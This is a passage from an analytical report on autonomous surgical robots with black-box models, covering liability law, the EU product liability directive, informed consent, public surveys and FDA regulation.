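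O'Sullivan and colleagues think the most serious risk of legal personhood is that it would relieve the manufacturer of responsibility. The manufacturer is the party that can retrain the model, so it should have a financial reason to do so. The resolution did not create this status, but Duffourc's *Dissecting Tort Liability for AI-Driven Technologies in Surgery* still mentions limited legal personhood as a potential approach.

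Giving a robot legal personhood would not solve the problem of criminal guilt. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, people are guilty if they freely chose a harmful act or did not bother to avoid it. A robot can do neither, so a prosecutor has to examine the people who made, sold, owned or operated it.

To convict an executive who hid failed tests, a prosecutor would have to prove what the executive knew and did, but would not have to explain an opaque network's reasoning. If everyone took proper care and nobody could have discovered the network's weakness, a patient may die without anyone having committed a crime. Punishing the surgeon in that case would not make later operations safer.

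### The European directive of 2024

The EU replaced its 1985 product liability rules with a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Devices already on the market by then stay under the old rules, so for some years two patients with the same injury may have different rights.

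The old directive covered movable goods, and on the majority view it covered software only if the software was part of a physical product. The new directive treats software itself as a product, so a company that supplies the policy for another firm's robot can be liable for it.

Patients still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Health Law Blog Sweden (2025) calls this "an often impossible task" when a black-box model is involved. The directive makes these things easier to prove.

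The first is disclosure. A patient who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. For the misplaced cut, the patient could ask for the log, the test results and perhaps access to the archived model for a replay. If the manufacturer refuses to comply with the order, the court presumes that the product was defective.

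The second is a set of other presumptions. A court presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when two conditions are met:

- The patient faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.
- The patient shows that they are likely.

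The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The misplaced cut might count as an obvious malfunction, in which case the patient would not need to rely on the rule on complexity. That rule would matter more for an injury such as a leaking bowel join, where nothing visibly went wrong. The patient would not have to explain the network but would still need some evidence, such as an unusual number of leaks with the same model version. National courts will have to decide what degree of likelihood is enough.

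An older European ruling may also help patients. According to Duffourc and Gerke, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that people are entitled to particularly high safety from medical devices for vulnerable patients, and that a manufacturer can be liable for a device that is only potentially defective. The case concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from groups of devices with a known fault. Every robot running the same model version has the same weights, so evidence from one hospital of a weakness in the model could support a patient's claim at another.

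Manufacturers can still avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Discovering a defect does not require understanding it, which weakens any argument that a defect was undiscoverable because it was hidden in a network. The manufacturer in the invented case could have tested the policy on images with added reflections before selling the robot, as the investigators did afterwards.

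The directive does not cover claims that a surgeon or hospital was negligent. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have required courts, under certain conditions, to presume a link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal, so national law still governs these claims. The withdrawal may matter less to patients than it seems, because they would generally have had to prove the fault first, and in the case of the misplaced cut the surgeon may not have been at fault.

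### The surgeon as a moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person shields the technology and its manufacturer from blame. O'Sullivan and colleagues had a similar worry that a human might stay in the loop only so that someone can be held responsible.

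There is some evidence that surgeons could end up in this position. Hashimoto and colleagues cite interviews in which surgeons generally accepted that they remain ultimately responsible as "captain of the ship". They add that courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool, and have held them liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software.

Manufacturers can use contracts to limit their liability. Black's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a case about software for preventing heart disease. Because the licence left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, the court held that the developer owed no duty of care in negligence on those matters.

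That result is defensible when a doctor has time to study a scan. A robot's manufacturer could write a similar clause making the surgeon responsible for every movement, including those nobody could stop in time. A court that enforced it would protect the manufacturer from liability for its own design.

But the objection does not apply to every supervising surgeon. A surgeon who approves a milling plan before the robot touches bone has time and good reason to look for mistakes. The surgeon supervising the misplaced cut had 1.2 seconds to notice the error and stop it. It would be fairer to make surgeons liable only for errors that a competent supervisor could have noticed and stopped. For faster errors, the manufacturer would be the natural defendant, because it decided how much warning the robot gives.

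Hashimoto and colleagues recommend certifying surgeons for particular AI tools, with training in each tool's known failures and limits. Certification would give courts a clearer measure of competence and could protect a surgeon who met it. It would not help with undiscovered failures, and certified surgeons would still be too slow to stop some cuts.

### Contracts, insurance and no-fault compensation

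Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose dividing duties in advance through "Robo-terms", modelled on Incoterms, the standard terms that set out which party in an international sale is responsible at each stage of delivery. Robo-terms would assign responsibility for each stage of a robotic operation. For example, a hospital might be responsible for positioning the patient, the surgeon for choosing the task and the manufacturer for every movement the robot makes while performing it.

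Under those terms, the manufacturer would be liable for the misplaced cut without any inquiry into the network. Much would depend on who wrote the terms. Hashimoto and colleagues note that companies supplying AI to hospitals may already shift risk through disclaimers and indemnity clauses, in which one party agrees to cover another's losses. A small hospital may have to accept whatever terms a large manufacturer offers. Patients do not sign the contract, so standard terms would need a regulator's approval or some other protection for them.

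O'Sullivan and colleagues favour insurance, which is how doctors already deal with liability, and expect court rulings against manufacturers to drive the market for it. An insurer needs to know how often a robot fails and at what cost, but not why. If a serious injury costs $500,000 on average and happens once in 1,000 operations, the insurer needs $500 per operation to cover claims. Early premiums would be partly guesswork, because after 300 operations without such an injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and the cost as high as $5,000 per operation.

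Ordinary liability insurance also pays only when the insured person or company is liable. It ensures that a successful claim can be paid, but it does not help a patient who cannot prove their claim.

Stricter liability would address that problem by requiring the companies that supply a robot to pay for the injuries it causes, whether or not anyone finds a defect. The patient would need only the log to prove the misplaced cut. The law would still need a way to tell which leaks and infections the robot caused, because some occur even in the best operations. Full liability might also discourage companies from selling a robot that injures fewer patients than surgeons do, since hospitals do not automatically pay for every injury a surgeon causes.

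In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie objects that such proposals stretch tort law beyond its proper limits, and considers no-fault compensation, in which a fund pays injured patients without deciding who was to blame. New Zealand already compensates many treatment injuries this way. A fund could quickly compensate the patient for the misplaced cut, and the surgeon would have less reason to be defensive about what happened.

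However, a manufacturer that never has to defend its robot may have less reason to find out why it failed. The fund could counter this by charging each manufacturer according to its robot's injury record and requiring complete logs and archived models as a condition of cover. It would still have to distinguish injuries caused by the robot from ordinary complications, but it could accept weaker evidence than a court does, because a payment would not imply that anyone had done wrong.

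## What patients can be told before they consent

Compensation helps a patient only after an injury. Before the operation, the patient can still refuse the robot, and the surgeon must give them enough information to decide. No surgeon can explain why a black-box model will choose one movement over another. Some writers infer that patients cannot give informed consent to such a robot, which follows only if patients need that explanation to decide.

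### The legal tests

Consent is valid when a competent patient chooses voluntarily after receiving appropriate information. Schiff and Borenstein (2019), in *How Should Clinicians Communicate With Patients*, write that this information usually includes the purpose of the treatment, its potential benefits and risks, and the alternatives. Surgeons cannot describe every conceivable risk, so the law requires them to disclose the material ones, and courts have had to define "material".

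British courts take their definition of a material risk from the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and women with diabetes have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not warn her, complications followed, and her son had serious disabilities. Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would. A professional singer, for example, may care about a small risk of hoarseness that most people would accept.

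Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, explains that US states use one of two standards for what doctors must tell patients before they consent. Some states require doctors to disclose the risks that a reasonable physician would generally disclose, and others require them to disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would expect to hear about. The physician-based standard gives little guidance on a new robot, because doctors have no general practice to follow yet. If the first surgeons to use the robot didn't tell patients about its autonomy, not telling them could become the standard.

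Doctors have more discretion over which alternatives to mention. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient who had chest pains, because she did not think they were appropriate. The court held that professional opinion determines whether an alternative is reasonable enough to require discussion, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* explains. At present, surgery by a human is plainly a reasonable alternative to surgery by an autonomous robot. If most surgeons came to regard operating by hand as inferior, they might no longer have to mention it, even to patients who would have preferred it.

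### What opacity keeps from the patient

A patient considering an autonomous robot may not know how its model works, how often it fails and for which patients, or who will be in control during the operation. Only the first of these gaps comes directly from the model's opacity, and it matters least for consent.

If two robots have the same complication rate in every group of patients and the same supervision arrangements, but one uses readable rules and the other a black-box model, the risks of the operation are identical. The Montgomery test concerns material risk, and a patient who knew those risks could make a sensible choice without being told how either robot works. A patient might still prefer the readable one, perhaps because investigators could learn more from an injury.

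Patients need a surgical robot's failure rates to compare it with a human surgeon. Given enough operations, a manufacturer can measure these rates without understanding the model. But the model's opacity makes it harder to tell which patients face a higher than average risk, so a surgeon may quote an average that is badly wrong for a particular patient.

The designers know who will be in control, and the surgeon can explain this to the patient. It is harder to explain how much that control can achieve. "I will be watching throughout" may be true, but a patient could take it to mean that the surgeon can stop any mistake. In the invented case of the misplaced cut, the surgeon had 1.2 seconds to intervene.

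Failing to tell a patient who will operate could also invalidate consent altogether. Pruski explains that under English law, a patient who was not told about a risk may sue for negligence, but one who never gave real consent to the treatment may sue for battery, which is unlawful touching. If a surgeon let a skilled vet perform an operation, the vet could face a battery charge even if the operation went perfectly, because patients are entitled to assume that a qualified practitioner will treat them. Pruski adds that in the US, a patient who expected a particular doctor but was treated by an AI-controlled robot might claim battery. No court seems to have decided such a claim.

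### Whether surgeons must disclose their own ignorance

In *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, Chappell and Teven (2023) discuss an invented patient, Ms A, who has severe swelling in her arm after breast cancer treatment. Her surgeon recommends that an AI-assisted robot harvest tissue from her abdomen. Ms A worries that a machine will do parts of her surgery, even though the surgeon will be in the room.

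Chappell and Teven argue that since even the programmers cannot follow the model's decisions, the surgeon cannot know exactly how the technology works and must tell the patient so. They also want the surgeon to explain when the automated parts occur and what the surgeon does during them, and to disclose that the model may be biased. They say "true informed consent" might be impossible because nobody has yet shown through extensive clinical experience that the procedure is safe. That reason would apply equally to a new operation performed by hand.

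That last doubt is overstated, because people who join the first trial of a drug also accept risks that nobody has measured, and their consent is valid if researchers are honest about this. Chappell and Teven themselves suggest review-board approval or a special disclosure on the consent form for AI that the FDA has not approved, and either would be pointless if consent were impossible.

Their argument about the surgeon's ignorance is stronger. The surgeon can admit it in one sentence, which helps the patient understand that confidence in the robot has to come from its test results, because nobody can predict its mistakes by studying the model.

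Pruski opposes special consent rules for AI. He argues that the law already requires doctors to disclose material risks, whatever causes them, and that using AI is not in itself a risk. Surgeons do not ask permission for each instrument, and anaesthetists do not list every monitor. Biased data and small samples are also problems in drug research and in the training of doctors. Patients rarely have the technical knowledge to question an AI system effectively, so he would rely on regulators to test it.

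The comparison with instruments works for a remote-controlled robot, which is one of Pruski's examples. It is weaker for a robot that chooses where to cut, since no other surgical instrument does that. Pruski's example of the vet also weakens his argument. If a perfect operation by the wrong person can be battery, equal risk alone does not determine whether the patient should know who is operating. He replies that regulation could give medical AI a status that makes explicit consent unnecessary. That is possible, but no surgical robot that chooses where to cut has that status now.

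The two sides differ less in practice than their conclusions suggest. Pruski accepts that existing law probably requires disclosure when a robot operates without meaningful human input, partly because of data-protection rules. He also thinks it is prudent, for now, to tell patients whenever AI has a substantial role. The two sides disagree mainly about a future in which such robots are routine. Pruski thinks objecting to them would then seem as odd as asking a laboratory to analyse a blood sample by hand.

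They also differ over what to do when a patient refuses the robot. Chappell and Teven say the surgeon should respect the refusal even if the robot has better results, and refer the patient elsewhere if necessary. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance says that patients who withhold consent to AI should not lose essential services. Pruski doubts that hospitals can always guarantee this, because eventually there may be no doctors willing to work without the technology. Patients who refuse the robot need surgeons who can still operate by hand, so hospitals have a reason to keep up manual practice even if the robot never fails.

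### When a patient's own account does not count

In *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care*, Khan and Ewuoso (2024) object to black-box models on grounds of justice. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who in 2007 described epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone "in their capacity as a knower". One form is testimonial injustice, in which people give a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice.

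Khan and Ewuoso argue that doctors commit this wrong when they fail to treat patients as credible sources on their own health, and that opacity makes it harder to detect. Suppose a model recommends a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids it. Nobody can inspect the model to see whether it gave the patient's beliefs any weight. A doctor who knows the patient can catch this omission but may miss smaller ones. Patients from groups poorly represented in the training data are most at risk, because the model has learned least about people like them.

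In surgery, the argument applies more clearly to planning than to movement. Suppose a patient says that an earlier surgeon found her bile ducts unusual, but this is not in her records. SRT-H works from camera images, so her account cannot reach the model, and the surgeon can know that without understanding the network. A planning model that takes her medical history as input is more troubling, because nobody can tell whether her account, once entered, affected the plan. If the surgeon already doubted her, a plan presented with confidence would be another reason to ignore her.

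The surgeon can prevent much of this harm by acting on what the patient says, for example by ordering another scan or operating without the robot. A robot that does not use any patient's account is, strictly speaking, not prejudiced against any of them. But leaving out these accounts does no harm to a patient with ordinary anatomy, whereas her warning might have prevented an injury.

Khan and Ewuoso suggest that patients should decide whether and how AI is used in their care. They say that a patient who accepts a black-box model, knowing how little anyone can explain about it, would consent to "uninformed consent". This reasonably describes accepting uncertainty. They add that such a patient also takes on some responsibility for a bad outcome, which is much harder to defend. An anaesthetised patient has no influence over the robot, and agreeing to an unknown risk does not mean accepting responsibility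 for a defect that the manufacturer could have found. Pruski rightly warns that hospitals should not use consent to shift blame onto patients.

### Accuracy against explanation: the citizens' juries

Most members of the public seem to prefer an accurate medical system to an explainable one when they have to choose. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers chose 18 members for each jury to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. The jurors heard from expert witnesses and deliberated for five days, then voted on which of three systems to use in each of four situations.

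| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. In the medical cases, they still reasoned that accuracy saves lives and avoids wasting kidneys. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where people need to know that they won, not the order in which the balls came up. In recruitment and criminal justice, the jurors valued explanations more, partly because people could use them to do better in future or to challenge bias.

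The result is good evidence against assuming that patients always want an explanation, but weaker evidence about surgery, because none of the situations involved it. The organisers also stipulated how accurate each system was, so jurors, unlike surgical patients, did not have to ask whether they could believe the figures. The choice of witnesses may have affected the votes too, because the medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, whereas the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems.

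Doctors may value explanations more than patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians were not asked to give up accuracy for it. Patients also have concerns beyond the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Some jurors asked who would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis, and the same issue came up in two Danish focus groups that helped design the study in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*.

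### Surveys on autonomous surgery

People are consistently warier of robots that act alone. Schiff and Borenstein cite a 2016 survey of 12,000 people in 12 countries, in which 47% would let a robot perform minor surgery instead of a doctor and 37% would let one perform major surgery. Participants in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* were also more willing to accept a robot for a low-risk operation, such as removing an appendix, than for brain surgery, and they wanted a thorough consent process.

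*Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 1,221 US adults conducted in October 2020. Respondents viewed autonomous surgery less favourably than robots that a surgeon controls or that only give guidance. Those with more education or better self-rated health were more open to autonomous surgery, while age made no significant difference. Opinion may have changed since the survey.

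Shen and colleagues conclude that concerns about safety, reliability and efficiency drive these attitudes. The evidence is shaky, because questions meant to measure the same concern often produced inconsistent answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency and anything below 0.5 is low, the questions on physical safety scored 0.22 and those on reliability 0.26.

The survey also left out supervised autonomy, in which a robot cuts by itself while a surgeon watches, so the answers do not show how people feel about the arrangement that matters most here. The survey's "semiautonomous" robot never acts without the surgeon's input, and its autonomous robot works without direct human interaction.

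A more recent survey suggests that many patients would arrive at a consent meeting with the wrong idea of who operates. In *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (2026), Elhadi, Abdullahi and colleagues surveyed 508 adults in the United Arab Emirates between July and November 2025 about surgeon-operated robots. Although 85% had heard of robotic surgery, only 38% knew that a surgeon controls the robot's arms from a console. About 71% worried about a malfunction and 47% about reduced human involvement. A third preferred robotic surgery, and 31% would refuse it even if it were the only treatment available. This was a convenience sample in which 79% had a degree and nearly a third worked in medicine or healthcare, so understanding in the wider population may be lower.

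Other people assume the opposite. *Public Perception of Robot-Assisted Spine Surgery* found that 84.3% of participants believed the robot could not operate without a surgeon in the room, and 79.6% believed it could not make autonomous decisions. Someone with these beliefs could agree to "robotic surgery" without realising that the robot would choose its own movements. After a live demonstration, the share who felt reassured by the robot rose from 61.3% to 81.9%, but a demonstration doesn't show how often patients are harmed. A hospital could therefore use demonstrations to make patients more willing to consent while leaving them no better informed about the risks.

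Nobody has established how much AI autonomy patients will accept. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a study that plans to ask about 300 Romanian adults to rate four scenarios in facial surgery, from AI that analyses scans to AI that writes a plan the surgeon rarely changes. No results have been published yet, and the scenarios cover planning the surgery, not performing it.

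### Laws that require disclosure of AI

At least one disclosure law in force appears broad enough to cover surgery. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use an AI system in relation to a treatment. The notice must say that the patient is interacting with AI, wording that poorly fits a patient under anaesthetic, and no court seems to have applied the rule to a surgical robot. A California law in force since 2025 covers only clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, so it does not apply to a robot's movements.

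A notice that AI is present would correct one false belief, but it would not include how often the robot fails or what the surgeon can do about a failure. A provider could therefore comply with a law that requires only this notice and still fail to disclose a material risk.

### A model disclosure

The following draft is for a gallbladder removal in which a robot like SRT-H clips and cuts the two tubes under a surgeon's supervision. X marks each missing fact.

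| What the surgeon tells the patient | What present evidence can supply |
|---|---|
| "I recommend removing your gallbladder by keyhole surgery. A robot would clip and cut two tubes, and I would do the rest." | Complete |
| "For about X minutes, the robot will choose its own movements while I watch." | No times from patients |
| "I can stop it at any moment, but I might not be quick enough to prevent a wrong cut. I would have about X seconds." | No measurements of surgeons taking over from such a robot |
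| "The robot has done this in X patients. X in 1,000 had a serious injury, compared with X in 1,000 when surgeons do it." | Surgeons' rates only; the robot's results come from eight pig gallbladders outside the body |
| "It is less reliable in people with X." | Unknown; the developers excluded organs with crossed tubes or a branching artery |
| "It learned from recordings. Neither I nor its makers can fully explain why it makes a particular movement." | Complete |
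| "If I have to take over, I will finish the operation myself. This happens in X of 100 operations." | No figures from patients |
| "The robot will record its images and movements. We will keep the recording for X months, and X may see it." | The hospital and manufacturer can decide this beforehand |
| "You can choose to have me do the whole operation instead." | Complete, if the hospital keeps a surgeon available |

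The statement about the mechanism is one of the few a surgeon could already make in full. Most of the missing facts are results from patients, and more explainable AI would not supply them. Until trials provide those results, the surgeon should say "nobody knows yet" instead of quoting the success rate in pigs.

A surgeon's own record is not a good substitute. Schiff and Borenstein discuss an invented case in which a surgeon reassures a nervous patient by saying she has used a guidance system in more than 30 operations. Even if none of those patients was seriously injured, 30 operations are too few to show that serious injuries are rare. Schiff and Borenstein advise her to also describe studies that compare the system with human surgeons. They also want manufacturers to give hospitals error rates for different groups of patients, even where the law does not require it.

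The figures could also go out of date between the consent meeting and the operation. If the manufacturer retrains the model in that time, the patient will have agreed to the risks of a version the robot no longer uses. The hospital could postpone the update until after the operation, or tell the patient about the new version and ask for consent again.

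## What regulators require before and after approval

A regulator can refuse to let a manufacturer sell a medical robot until it supplies results from patients. US and European device law both require evidence that a device works and information for its users, but neither generally requires anyone to be able to explain why a model produced a particular output.

### The route to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class largely determines its route to market. Agler describes the main routes.

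| Route | Devices | What the manufacturer must show | Must someone explain the model's outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device, the "predicate" | No |
| De Novo | Moderate risk, with no predicate | Safety and effectiveness under "special controls", rules the FDA writes for that type of device | Only if the special controls say so |
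| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness on the device's own evidence | No |

Under the 510(k) route, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A robot like SRT-H, which clips and cuts by itself, would probably fail this test if its predicate were a remote-controlled robot. The surgeon makes the cuts with a remote-controlled robot, so whether the surgeon can stop a wrong cut in time is a new question.

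Autonomy does not automatically rule out the 510(k) route. Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy that reproduces FDA classifications, lists a Class II (moderate risk) robot that plans and carries out movements on bone under a user's supervision. The robot falls under the regulation for stereotaxic instruments, which describes a rigid frame for positioning probes in the brain. In a white paper on AI regulation, the surgeons' society SAGES complains that the classes were designed for devices with fixed functions. A bone-milling robot follows a plan that the surgeon can inspect. If the FDA cleared a robot with a learned policy by comparison with it, that safeguard could be lost without anyone deciding to remove it.

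Agler warns manufacturers that adding autonomy may move a Class II device to premarket approval. The first robot that relies on machine learning could instead take the De Novo route, which would have lasting effects because later robots could use it as their predicate. The special controls could require a scissor lock or a minimum warning time, as well as some account of the model. For software that helps radiologists judge suspicious lesions, the FDA's special controls already require a detailed description of the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. An engineer can write such a description for a black-box model because it covers how the model is built, not why it reached a given answer.

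US law considers explainability when deciding whether some software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that advises a health professional falls outside the FDA's device rules if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This gives developers of advisory software a reason to make its reasoning visible, since a black-box version would need FDA review. The incentive doesn't extend to more dangerous devices such as surgical robots, which could never qualify because another criterion excludes software that processes medical images.

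### The evidence the FDA asks for

When a manufacturer adds an autonomous function, Agler advises reducing any new risks to an acceptable level. She lists six possible means: human factors testing, bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and validation of the algorithm. All six measure what the device does or how people use it, so a manufacturer could carry them all out on a model it cannot explain.

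Before a company can test a significant-risk device, such as a robot that cuts tissue, on patients, the FDA must grant an investigational device exemption based on earlier bench and animal results, and an ethics board must approve the trial. SRT-H's eight procedures on organs outside the body would be early evidence in such an application. The company would still need to test the robot with bleeding, breathing and unusual anatomy.

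Human factors testing checks whether the intended users can operate the device safely. It could supply the missing measurements of how quickly surgeons take over from a robot. The FDA's general advice is to include at least 15 people from each group of users, which is enough to find a confusing button but not a rare lapse. If one surgeon in 20 would fail to stop a wrong cut, the chance that all 15 participants succeed is

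0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so nearly half of such tests would miss the problem. A manufacturer that relies on supervision as its main safeguard would need a much larger test.

In January 2025 the FDA announced draft guidance on devices with AI software (Federal Register, 2025). According to an FDA bulletin, the draft recommends what to include in a marketing submission and how to manage the device from design to maintenance. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but a company that ignores it can expect more questions from the agency.

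Two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, objected to the draft. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that industry groups wanted a more tailored approach because the draft concentrated on complex AI and did not address simpler systems. The objection is reasonable for a camera holder, which should not need the same documentation as a robot that cuts. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that the FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, to be published if resources allowed.

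### The draft guidance on surgical robots

On 24 September 2026, the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) listed a draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for robotically-assisted surgical devices. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page document covering topics including system stability and delay, control of the instruments' motion and position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. An engineer can measure most of these from outside the model.

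The draft excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), by the insurer Medmarc. It covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner, although the FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to the excluded systems.

That boundary is unclear for supervised autonomy. The draft might cover SRT-H because a surgeon would supervise it, or exclude it because it chooses its own movements. It is also unclear whether the draft covers a robot that a surgeon controls for most of the operation but that sews one row of stitches alone. If the final version does not settle this, a manufacturer could argue for whichever interpretation has the easier requirements.

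Comments on the draft have focused on other matters. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. How far the FDA accepts success in simulation as evidence could matter a good deal for robots that run learned policies, because a company can test a policy thousands of times in simulation but only a few dozen times in pigs.

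The FDA left autonomous robots to a public workshop scheduled for 2–3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invites manufacturers, health professionals and patients to describe their experience with such devices. According to Medmarc, the agenda also includes terminology, technical considerations, likely benefits and risks, and future policy. Since the FDA is still discussing terminology, specific rules for these devices are some way off.

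Meanwhile, development continues, and Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including robots that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027 include AI and surgical robots.

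### Information for users

A device's labelling includes its instructions as well as the text on the package. For a prescription device, it must tell the professional what the device is for, how to use it and which hazards to expect. A surgeon can use this information without knowing how the model works, and a warning such as "Do not use when the artery branches before reaching the gallbladder" is useful even if nobody knows why the model fails there.

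The FDA came closest to asking for explanations in 2024, when it published transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators. The principles define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A black-box model's logic is not available, so a manufacturer could follow the principles without explaining how the model reaches its outputs.

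That seems the right order of priority, given how poorly many explanations perform in tests with clinicians. But labelling can list only the limits someone has found. SRT-H's developers could warn surgeons that they had not tested the robot on crossed tubes, but they could not say how it would handle them.

### Retraining the model

A manufacturer will want to retrain its model as recordings accumulate. Ordinarily, a US manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a cleared device. Since the end of 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer may later make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

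The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make; the methods it will use to collect data and to retrain, test and release the model; and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. For a robot that clips and cuts, a plan might allow retraining on more recordings of the same tasks. Dissecting tissue would be a new use, so teaching the robot to do it would require a new review.

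The test for accepting a new version is the most important part. Suppose a plan lets the manufacturer release a retrained policy if it makes no more errors than the old one on 500 recorded scenes. These invented results would pass:

| | Old version correct | Old version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New version correct | 484 | 8 |
| New version wrong | 6 | 2 |

The new version makes 8 errors instead of 10, but six of the 8 are in scenes the old version handled correctly. Surgeons who had learned the old version's weaknesses would not expect these errors. A better plan would require the manufacturer to examine every new error and withhold the update if any could seriously injure a patient. Testers can find the six scenes without understanding how either version works. An explanation might help afterwards if it revealed that all six errors had a common cause.

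AdvaMed wants the FDA to make its guidance on these plans consistent with its other documents and to limit the burden on manufacturers, according to RAPS (2025). Its members have a clear interest in broad plans, which save manufacturers many submissions. But a broader plan means the FDA knows less about the model that will eventually be used on patients.

A device may rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model built by another company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA has raised the possibility that this company could change the model on its own initiative. The agency is considering a voluntary programme in which foundation model developers would give it confidential information about their models. The device manufacturer would still have to show that its product is safe. For a surgical robot, the simplest protection is a contract that lets the manufacturer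 keep one fixed version of the model and refuse updates until it has tested them.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

These remarks on foundation models come from the FDA's (2026) discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, issued on 18 August. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate what the FDA will expect in future submissions. The FDA asks 26 questions in the paper, with comments due by 19 October 2026.

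The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI considers rating a device's risk on two axes. According to Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), one axis is the consequence of an incorrect output, and the other is the activity the device performs, including how independently it acts. The second axis runs from functions that only provide information, such as a risk score, to functions that prescribe a drug by themselves.

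The scheme suits surgical robots well, even though its examples come from elsewhere in medicine. It distinguishes a camera holder, which acts with some independence but seldom causes serious harm, from software that could cause serious harm by proposing where to cut but does not act. A robot that cuts by itself rates high on both independence and potential harm. A single scale of autonomy would rank it with the camera holder if both performed tasks under supervision. Neither axis measures opacity, so two equally independent robots would get the same rating even if only one had a readable plan. It is also unclear whether the paper would cover such robots. A vision-language-action model might count as generative AI because it generates movements from images and words.

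The paper also considers evaluating these devices roughly as the medical profession evaluates doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. It notes that "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". Examiners instead assess a sample of each clinician's knowledge and reasoning.

Testing doctors on a sample of cases is reasonable because examiners know a good deal about how people generalise. Someone who can identify a bile duct in 50 patients will probably recognise it when the light changes. A learned policy may not, and it has no reasoning that an examiner could question. A sample of test cases is therefore weaker evidence about a black-box policy than about a trainee. The comparison with doctors would fit better if the policy had to produce readable intermediate results, such as an outline of the duct, that examiners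 could mark separately from its movements.

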